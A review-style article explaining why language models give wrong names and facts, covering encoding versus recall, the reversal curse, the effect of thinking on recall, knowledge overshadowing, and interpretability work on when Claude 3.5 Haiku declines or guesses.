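Two further results suggest that real models are less fragile than this. First, mixing the practice questions into the biographies from the start of training raised accuracy to 86.6%, even with one biography per person. Second, varied text about some people improved answers about others. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, whose biographies stayed the same, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. (The starting figure is not 9.7% because the setup was slightly different.) Adding ordinary text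 from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the extra text had to resemble the biographies.

The web describes famous books and papers in many ways, which may likewise help a model recall the authors of obscure ones.

### Testing commercial models with Wikipedia

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) looked for the same failure in 13 models from Google and OpenAI. The researchers used an automated process to extract 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, their stand-in for the training text. Each fact links two things, such as the Scottish band Love and Money and its bassist, Bobby Paterson. The researchers wrote ten questions per fact, six of which test encoding and recall.

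| Task | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding: completion | The opening of the band's article, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Encoding: question in context | The same opening, followed by a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Recall: direct question, in two wordings | A question asking which bassist helped form the band | Bobby Paterson |
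| Recall: reversed question, in two wordings | A question asking which band Bobby Paterson helped form | Love and Money |

The other four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions, which test recognition.

Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1. If $c$ of the answers were correct and $i$ were incorrect, the score for question $q$ was

$$g(q)=\frac{c}{c+i}$$

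The researchers counted a fact as encoded if the score was above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as known if it was above 0.5 on all four recall questions. They tested recall with and without thinking, which is text that a model writes for itself before it answers. Some of the models, including GPT-5, are built to write this text, and the researchers told the others, including GPT-4.1, to work step by step.

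| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but never recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the full set of facts. Without thinking, however, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the full set and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these figures fell to 11% and 12%. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded about 87% of the facts it could not recall with or without thinking. Most of the smallest Gemma model's failures were on facts it had not encoded, which made up 85% of the full set.

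The researchers found the same pattern when they compared rare facts, from the fifth of pages with the fewest views, with popular facts, from the fifth with the most. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of five points. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Earlier work usually attributed errors about rare facts to limited capacity. On this evidence, a strong model has stored most of the rare facts on Wikipedia but often fails to recall them directly.

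### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. This difference would create a gap between the share of facts encoded and the share known even if all six tasks were equally hard. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task, independently of the others. It would encode $1-0.1^2$, or 99%, of the facts, but know only $0.9^4$, or 66%. These figures are close to the real results for the strongest models.

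In reality, a model that passes one task about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the scoring rule has a smaller effect than this. The separate results for direct and reversed questions give a better idea of its size. Among the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9%, both reversed questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. It therefore failed to recall 35% of encoded facts under the strict rule, but 17% when the questions followed the same direction as the Wikipedia text. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how often the model would fail when a person asks a single question, such as who wrote a book.

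A second problem is that a model might infer the answer from the context without having stored it. The contexts average 116 words and contain many clues. For example, one fact in the set is that the American Museum of Natural History borrowed a fossil called "Apex" in December 2024. A model that had never processed anything about the loan could sensibly guess that museum. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by rejecting facts that were easy to guess and by turning thinking off for the encoding tasks. The low score of the smallest Gemma model suggests that the contexts rarely give the answer away. But a stronger model is also better at inference, so some of its apparent advantage in encoding may come from guessing well. Testing the models on Wikipedia passages written after their training ended would show how much of the advantage comes from guessing.

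The facts are also fairly prominent, since even the least-viewed pages are Wikipedia articles, which other websites copy. Calderon and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other kinds of text. Most research papers have no Wikipedia article, so the finding that models encode nearly everything should not be extended to little-cited papers. For those papers, missing facts may well be the main cause of wrong names.

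The researchers did test several of their other choices:

- Raising the passing score from 0.5 to 0.99 left encoding close to its ceiling in the strongest models, and recall failures made up a larger share of the errors.
- A second grader, GPT-5, agreed with the original one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 98.2% of 4,160 answers.
- Three ways of handling partly correct answers gave almost the same results.
- Eight answers per question were enough to estimate the share of facts passed to within about half a percentage point.
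- The researchers checked by hand 237 facts on which the leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty.

These checks make it unlikely that the grading caused the gap, but they do not address the difference between passing one task and passing four, or the possibility that the model inferred answers from context.

### The reversal curse

"Who wrote this book?" and "What did this person write?" are about the same fact. A database that can answer one can answer the other, but a language model may be able to answer only one. A sentence that gives the author before the title trains the model to produce the title from the author, but not the reverse.

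*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with invented people and descriptions, such as Uriah Hawthorne, composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The training sentences always gave the name first for one set of 30 facts and the description first for another set of 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. After fine-tuning GPT-3 on these sentences, the researchers asked it about the facts in both directions.

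| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description first | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

The model could nearly always name the composer if the training sentences read "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", but never if they read "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". In the second case, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the same set. The 30 wordings did not help, because they all kept the same order. The model could reverse the statement when the original sentence was in the prompt.

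"The Reversal Curse" reports that GPT-4 recalled some real facts better in one direction than the other. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would provide, because nobody outside OpenAI could check the order in which the training text stated these facts, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

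The order of names and titles could affect a model's recall of who wrote academic papers in particular. A title page prints the title above the authors, but most reference lists put the authors first. If a paper appears only in such lists, a model is trained to predict the title from the authors, whereas answering "Who wrote this paper?" requires recalling the authors from the title. This is a plausible cause of some wrong names, although the experiments with invented composers don't show how many.

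Some training methods can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in a text, and 0% for Llama, which learns by predicting the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), models trained on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact, became much better at answering reversed questions. However, training a model to fill gaps does not work for every kind of fact. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model to restore missing words in their set of biographies, it could answer questions about birth dates and university subjects but did badly on most other details.

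### What recognition adds

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on direct and reversed questions. When the models had to produce the answer themselves, all but one did worse on the reversed questions. In multiple-choice form, nine did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. A model that had learned no link from Bobby Paterson to Love and Money should struggle with the reversed question even in multiple-choice form. The researchers conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, and that the models have the association in both directions.

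This is a reasonable account of today's strong models, but the multiple-choice results have another possible explanation. The options for the reversed question include "Love and Money". With that name in the prompt, the model can use only the direction it learned from Wikipedia, from the band to its bassist, and match the result with the name in the question. Similarly, a model that can't produce a book's title from its author's name might pick the title from a list by recalling the author of each one. Recognizing the right answer therefore shows that the model stored the fact in at least one direction, but not necessarily both.

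The new results don't overturn the experiment with invented composers either, in which the researchers knew that the text gave each fact in only one order. Facts on Wikipedia usually appear elsewhere on the web, often in the opposite order, so a strong model may have learned both directions of the Love and Money fact from different documents, one more weakly than the other.

### Why thinking before answering helps

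Thinking can help even with questions that have no steps to work through, such as who wrote a book. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with thinking on or off, so the stored facts were the same in both conditions. They used 1,000 questions from the SimpleQA Verified benchmark and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. A quarter of the EntityQuestions questions had the form "Who is the author of [X]?"

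When the models answered each question 100 times, thinking raised the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once, in some cases nearly doubling it. So thinking produced correct answers that hardly ever appeared without it, rather than only making likely answers more likely. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that the improvement came mainly from better recall.

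The researchers then looked for the cause in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced its thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler contains no information, but it gives the model more tokens to process before it answers. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA Verified, though, the benefit grew only until the input was about 2,000 tokens long and then declined.

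The content of a model's thinking also affects recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from thinking passages like this one, deleted any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking turned off. Given the first nine kings of Nepal, the model named the tenth correctly. On both sets of questions, real facts helped considerably more than filler of the same length. The researchers call this factual priming, and it recovered most of the improvement that thinking produced over repeated attempts.

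Factual priming may also explain why models did so well on the Wikipedia encoding tasks. The opening of an article supplies dozens of related facts, almost none of which appear in a bare question.

A model can prime itself with a false fact. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the facts in each passage of thinking. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of the answers were correct when all the checked facts were true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. On SimpleQA Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. This does not prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, since something else may have caused both in the same attempt. The results are consistent, though, with how naming the wrong first author of a paper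 can lead a model to list that person's colleagues as co-authors.

Choosing only attempts with true facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. These modest gains require a way to check the facts.

In the Wikipedia tests, thinking also mainly helped models recall facts they had stored. Models built for thinking used it to recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of those they had not stored. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, and cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from nine points to two.

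Telling a model to think is not always enough to make it recall a fact it has stored. When the Gemma models worked step by step, they were more likely to give a right answer at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to give it consistently. Even models trained to think learn mostly on problems in areas such as mathematics. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that these models do not by default think as well as they can when a question calls for recall, and that further training with rewards for correct answers can improve their thinking.

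### Right answers that a model never gives

A model may store some facts so inaccessibly that it never produces them, however often someone asks. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model about 1,700 questions on four subjects, including the authorship of books and other works, and collected 1,000 answers to each question.

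They then measured how well different scores separated right answers from wrong ones. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and one of the models, Gemma 2, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The candidate answers included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. When the score was the probability that the model would generate the answer, the right answer scored higher in three of the eight pairs, so $K$ was 0.375.

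The researchers compared this with a score based on the model's hidden states. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell right answers from wrong ones, using up to 2,000 other questions. For the Volvo question, the probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, so $K$ was 1. On average, $K$ was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on the model's output probabilities. They call this difference hidden knowledge, and it ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

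For 56% of the questions, all of the model's 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers added the right answer to the list and scored it with the probe. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model had not produced it once.

That is strong evidence that hidden states can contain useful information that never reaches the output. It is less certain that this information is the fact itself. A probe that picks the right novelist could be relying on a match between the writer's usual genre and the book's title, much as GPT-4o could have used a researcher's speciality to pick the right author list. The probe might also have favoured the right answer because, in these cases, it was the only candidate the model had not written. Researchers could test this by adding wrong names that the model had not written either. The study covered only fairly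 small models, which may have more trouble recalling facts than the largest ones.

The same failure of recall limited the practical benefit, because a probe can only choose among answers the model generates. Taking each model's most probable token at every step gave the right answer to 21.2% of the questions on average. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from the 1,000 attempts raised this to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

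## A stronger association in place of the right one

A model may also give a wrong answer because most of the question is strongly associated with that answer, even though one detail rules it out. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The right answer is Yi Tay, but the model named Kaplan, an author of a much better-known paper on scaling laws. The phrase "scaling laws" probably appears near Kaplan's name far more often than near Tay's. A similar effect may explain why GPT-4.1 merged references with similar titles.

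### Weighing two answers

Suppose that Baker first proposed an idea and Martin later wrote a popular book about it. Documents about the idea mention Martin much more often than Baker, although none of them credits Martin with proposing it. Suppose also that the idea alone makes the odds 20 to 1 in favour of Martin. A user asks who first proposed it, and the words "first proposed" favour Baker by 5 to 1. Multiplying the two gives the final odds for Martin:

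$$\frac{20}{1}\times\frac{1}{5}=\frac{4}{1}$$

The model gives Martin an 80% probability and Baker 20%. At temperature zero it answers "Martin" every time, which contradicts a training text that credits only Baker.

The model has learned something about who proposed the idea, since Baker's probability would be only about 5% without the words "first proposed". But it gives those words too little weight. Every document that names the originator names Baker, so the words should favour him by far more than 20 to 1.

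Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, write the same calculation with logarithms, so that the effects add up instead of multiplying:

$$\log P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\log P(\text{answer})+\sum_i\Psi_i$$

Each $\Psi_i$ is the logarithm of the factor by which one phrase in the prompt multiplies the answer's probability. In the example, Martin starts with a lead of 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20), and the words "first proposed" reduce it by 1.6, to 1.4. The formula assumes that the phrases act independently, which is only roughly true of real sentences.

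Sun and colleagues give an example from OLMo-7B, an open model with a public training text. The model had to complete a name beginning with "El", for a successful singer from New York. Elvis Crespo would have been right, but the model wrote "Elton John". Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made that answer even more likely, because John wrote songs for the film and the word "never" did not cancel the association. They traced such associations back to OLMo's training text.

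### Early counts of words that appear together

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of error in GPT-J. For each possible answer to a question, they counted the documents in the Pile, GPT-J's training text, that mentioned both that answer and the subject of the question.

| Statement to complete | Right answer (documents) | GPT-J's answer (documents) |
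|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| *La Promesse* was created in | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |

In 38% of GPT-J's failures, its answer appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. When the right answer hardly ever appeared with the subject, the figure was 95%. That rise is partly arithmetic, because almost any wrong answer will outnumber a very rare right one. In the other 62% of failures, the wrong answer had no such advantage, so these counts don't explain most of the errors.

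Counting how often each candidate answer appeared with the subject was often a good guide to the truth. When Kang and Choi allowed only answers of the right kind, choosing the one with the highest count was correct about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J was. Such associations are therefore useful to learn in pretraining, even though they sometimes mislead the model.

*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that models tend to learn which words appear together instead of the facts that connect them, and that they store the two in different layers. Resetting the upper layers after fine-tuning removed much of the word association and helped models learn new facts in a form they could use for reasoning.

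### Knowledge overshadowing

This kind of error is called overshadowing, a name that comes from *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). It occurs when a question contains several conditions and the model's answer fits the dominant ones but not the rest. For example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un", who fits the country but not the profession.

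In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by training models on text they had written themselves. One set of training examples asked where various events took place. For every five events with the answer "Dubai", there was one with the answer "Istanbul". Overshadowing occurs if the model answers "Dubai" for the Istanbul event too. They measured it with the ratio

$$R=\frac{\Pr(\text{common answer}\mid\text{question about the exception})}{\Pr(\text{common answer}\mid\text{question about a common case})}$$

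A value of 0 means that the model never gives the common answer for the exception, and a value of 1 means that it gives it as often as in the common cases. They then trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens with the same structure, and varied one quantity at a time. The results fitted three formulas:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c},\qquad R(S)=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

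- $P$ is the number of common statements for each exception. The experiments used ratios from 2 to 100.
- $L$ is the length of the question divided by the length of the detail that marks the exception. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the detail "singer" is one token out of seven, so $L$ is 7.
- $S$ is the number of parameters in the model.
- The other symbols are constants fitted to the results.

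Because of the logarithm, going from 2 common statements per exception to 10 raises $R$ as much as going from 10 to 50. The formulas can hold only over a limited range, since they give negative rates for small values and rates above the possible maximum for very large ones. Within the tested range, formulas fitted to the random tokens predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences with an average error of 8%.

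GPT-4o, a commercial model, also showed the effect of length. When a short question asked about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it correctly gave a 0% chance that the cat was alive. When a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50%, the usual answer for the original thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive.

### Subtracting the stronger association

If a model has learned the right answer but a wrong one outweighs it, removing the extra weight should bring the right answer back. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method that runs the model twice, once on the full question and once with the overlooked detail hidden. The method then divides each answer's probability in the first run by its probability in the second. The calculation for Baker and Martin would be as follows.

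| Answer | Full question | "First proposed" hidden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | 80% | 95.2% | 0.84 |
| Baker | 20% | 4.8% | 4.2 |

Baker now comes first, because dividing removes the 20-to-1 advantage and leaves only the effect of the detail. On one set of questions about when invented events took place, the method raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0%. On the TriviaQA quiz, a Llama 2 model's score barely changed, from 56.0% to 56.3%. This is good evidence that the models had often learned the right answer and that something else in the question outweighed it.

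### Overshadowing during training

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, tracked overshadowing during training. They trained models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random tokens and tested them after each pass through the text. The overshadowing rate often rose to nearly 100% early in training, then fell to zero. Larger models reached the peak sooner and recovered faster.

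Huang and colleagues explain this by the training loss. Common statements account for most of the loss at first, so training mainly improves the model's predictions of those. Once the model predicts them well, the exceptions make up more of the remaining loss and begin to shape the parameters. Models trained on larger texts needed more passes to recover, and the researchers suggest that training for large commercial models ends before they have learned many of the exceptions properly.

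This complicates the earlier finding that larger models show more overshadowing. Zhang and colleagues trained their models until the loss stopped improving and still found errors, while Huang and colleagues found almost none at the end of training. The effect of model size may therefore depend on how long training lasts.

### Choosing between two similar scientists

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current commercial models make this mistake with real people. The researchers collected Wikipedia-based profiles of 9,090 scientists and looked for pairs with very similar careers. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fitted both scientists, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. Removing faulty items left 2,925 questions.

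One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten.

The researchers asked each question in two ways. One version gave only the two names, so the model had to recall the relevant facts. The other also supplied both profiles. None of the models could search the web.

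The researchers also tested for the decisive fact by asking "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" and the same question about Witten in separate conversations. If a model answers both correctly but still chooses Einstein, missing information about the prize does not explain its mistake.

| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Errors when both separate answers were right | Share of errors with both separate answers right |
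|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.1% | 0% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
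| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 6.2% | 53.0% |

With only the names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. With the profiles, there were no errors in six of the eight settings. In six settings, more than half of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Gemini's low error rates should be interpreted with some caution because it helped write the questions.

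A model could also answer both yes-or-no questions correctly by luck. One right answer is always "yes" and the other "no", so a model that guesses "yes" with probability $q$ each time gets both right with probability $q(1-q)$ and both wrong with the same probability. The number of times a model gets both wrong is therefore a rough estimate of how often it gets both right by luck. DeepSeek without reasoning made 600 errors after answering both questions correctly and 21 after answering both wrongly, so blind guessing explains few of the 600. Educated guesses are harder to rule out, because they would be right more often than wrong.

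Knowing the facts helped some models much more than others. Claude with high thinking got 2.6% of questions wrong when it had both facts right, and 28.9% of the rest. For DeepSeek without reasoning, the figures were 34.5% and 41.3%. DeepSeek could state the facts when asked directly but seems to have barely used them when choosing between the two people.

Errors depended most on whether a model had learned the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate. GPT-5.2 with high thinking answered 46% of questions incorrectly when it got only that fact wrong, compared with 32% when it got only the fact about the right candidate wrong. The difference was in the same direction in all eight settings.

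The researchers also wrote 500 questions about everyday actions, and the models' error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. A similar question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, as people usually do over short distances, but the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned.

### Can the question shift the balance?

Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a mathematical model in which two paths lead to an answer. Each path starts from a cue in the question and follows a relation that the cue brings up. One path leads to the right answer, and the other is a shortcut to the wrong one. Let $f$ be how common a path is in the training text, and $a$ the probability that the path produces its answer. The odds in favour of the wrong answer are then at least roughly

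$$\frac{f_{\text{shortcut}}}{f_{\text{right}}}\times\frac{a_{\text{shortcut}}}{a_{\text{right}}}$$

If the shortcut is more common and at least as reliable, the wrong answer is more probable.

This result assumes that the question does not shift the balance between the two candidates. Under that assumption, the model must follow the more common path, so the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion. The assumption also conflicts with the test results. If it always held, a model would choose the same person whether the last sentence ruled out Einstein or Witten, and would be wrong in one of the two cases. The error rates are well below 50%, which suggests that the decisive fact usually does affect the choice.

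Hu and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail, for instance when the training text often discusses the two candidates together. They also give a more realistic version, in which the question can raise or lower the weight of each path by a factor of up to $B$. At most, the question multiplies the right path's weight by $B$ and divides the shortcut's by $B$, which changes the odds by a factor of $B^2$. The shortcut therefore always keeps the greater weight if it starts with more than $B^2$ times the weight of the right path. In the Baker and Martin example, a $B^2$ of 5 is too small to overcome the shortcut's 20-fold advantage.

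This version fits the results better, but nobody has measured $B$ or the starting odds for these models. Hu and colleagues call their evidence behavioural because it consists only of questions and answers. They could not search the companies' training text or look inside the models, so they cannot show that a frequency imbalance caused any particular error.

Negation may also contribute by making the right fact harder to recall. The Witten question requires the model to use the fact that someone did *not* win a prize, which the separate questions don't require. But negation alone doesn't explain the errors, because models made almost none with the same wording when they had the profiles.

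### Why fame does not explain the errors

Hu and colleagues found that models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous than the right one. They measured fame with a score based on each scientist's Wikipedia page views, page length and external links. The error rate was lower in all eight settings, falling from 34.2% to 17.4% for Claude with low thinking and from 13.5% to 8.2% for GPT-5.2 with high thinking. If models simply preferred famous people, errors should have been more common in these cases.

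This is probably because the training text contains more about famous people, including the facts that rule them out as answers. A model can more easily learn that Einstein won a Nobel Prize than which prizes a little-known chemist won.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come instead from relation-specific associations, which link a person to a particular attribute, such as an award, a university or a post, regardless of the person's overall fame. Ten questions produced wrong answers in all eight settings, and each depended on such an attribute. One, for example, required choosing between the chemists Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold on the basis of an award. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require counting how often the training text links each person to the attribute. Researchers could do that with an open model such as OLMo.

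### Crediting an idea to its best-known exponent

The same reasoning applies to ideas. A model probably tends to credit an idea to the person mentioned most often alongside it in the training text. That person is often the idea's best-known proponent, but not necessarily the most famous person in the field. The model named Kaplan because of his link to scaling laws, and it would have been less likely to name a more famous computer scientist without that link.

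People make this mistake too. In *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, Radu and Rocher (2026) criticise scholars who cite famous figures and overlook the original sources, and warn that language models could further erase under-credited work. They argue this without measuring how often models do it.

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence from a test that asked 11 models to attribute thousands of quotations. Models were more accurate for more famous authors, with fame measured by the number of Google results for the name, but even the best models named the right author only about 25–27% of the time on one of the two sets of quotations. With fame held equal across groups, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about ten percentage points more accurate for white men than for any other group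 in that set. These figures show whose quotations models recognise, but not whether models credit famous people with obscure authors' quotations.

The false references that Zhao and colleagues found come a little closer, because any real researchers named in them tended to be prolific. But the papers did not exist, so no one lost credit for writing them.

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models on 21 inventions and discoveries that people from different countries have claimed. The questions were in 12 languages, and only 4.6% of the 75,896 answers presented one claimant as the inventor without naming a rival. The share was higher where a well-known English-speaking claimant faced less prominent rivals. It was 23.6% for insulin, where Frederick Banting is much better known than the Romanian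 scientist Nicolae Paulescu.

Models mentioned the best-known names, the Wright brothers, Bell and Newton, in 98–100% of the relevant answers, whatever the language. They mentioned less prominent claimants more often when the question was in the claimant's own language. For example, Alexander Popov, a Russian claimant to the invention of radio, appeared in 85% of answers to Russian questions and 48% of answers in other languages.

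The wording of the question also mattered. When asked who invented something, 11.2% of answers named one person and no rival, compared with only 3.1% when the question named two claimants and asked which of them was the inventor. The odds example would predict this, since a rival's name in the question adds weight to that rival.

Even so, these results measure which names appear in an answer, and several of the disputes are unresolved. A direct test would use ideas with a documented originator and a better-known proponent, and count how often a model credits the proponent. If the training text were public, researchers could also separate cases where the documents contain the same mistake from cases where they only mention the proponent more often.

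## Why a model answers when it does not know

A model names the wrong author only when it lacks the right name or fails to recall it, and then gives another name instead of abstaining (saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to answer).

A model can be much better at avoiding the second failure but no better at avoiding the first. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that the test counts unattempted questions separately from wrong answers.

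| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

The two models got about the same number of questions right, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers because it almost never declined to answer.

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

A base model is not trained to abstain when it does not know an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". Without the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant, the model continued with "Pickleball". The name was unfamiliar, but sentences like this one usually end with a sport. When the researchers asked the same question in the assistant format, the model replied that it could find no record of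 such a sports figure.

To find out what produced the apology, the researchers built a more readable copy of the model out of 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a person's first name. They could then trace which features strengthened or weakened others for a given prompt. Because the copy is imperfect, they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

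They found the following mechanism.

1. Any question to the assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, which make an apology more likely. Declining is therefore the default.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both of the other groups. The model then answers.

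"Michael Batkin" triggers the first two steps and the model declines to answer, while "Michael Jordan" triggers the third and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

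Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change the features by far more than the features vary on ordinary prompts, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### The Karpathy case

The same paper applies this to a false attribution. The researchers asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which is by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the paper and is less famous, the model said it could not confidently name anything he had written.

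For Batson, the features behaved as they had for Batkin. Two features for unknown names and the "can't answer" features were active, while the "known answer" features were not. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the other two groups weakened and the model invented an answer. The effect grew as they turned the features up.

That result suggested that the model may have gone wrong on Karpathy because his name activated the "known answer" features although the model had no answer ready. The researchers found several of these features active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. The active features were suppressing the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and with strong enough suppression the model declined to answer.

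The features that prevented a refusal responded to Karpathy's familiar name, but a correct answer required knowing the link between that name and a paper's title. Without the refusal, the model made a plausible guess by naming a famous paper from Karpathy's field, so it gave false credit to the researcher with the better-known name.

The answer almost certainly contradicts the training text. The paper is one of the most cited in computer science, so its three authors are named many times in any large collection of text. Overshadowing may have contributed to the choice of title, because Karpathy co-wrote a different well-known paper, about the ImageNet image-recognition competition.

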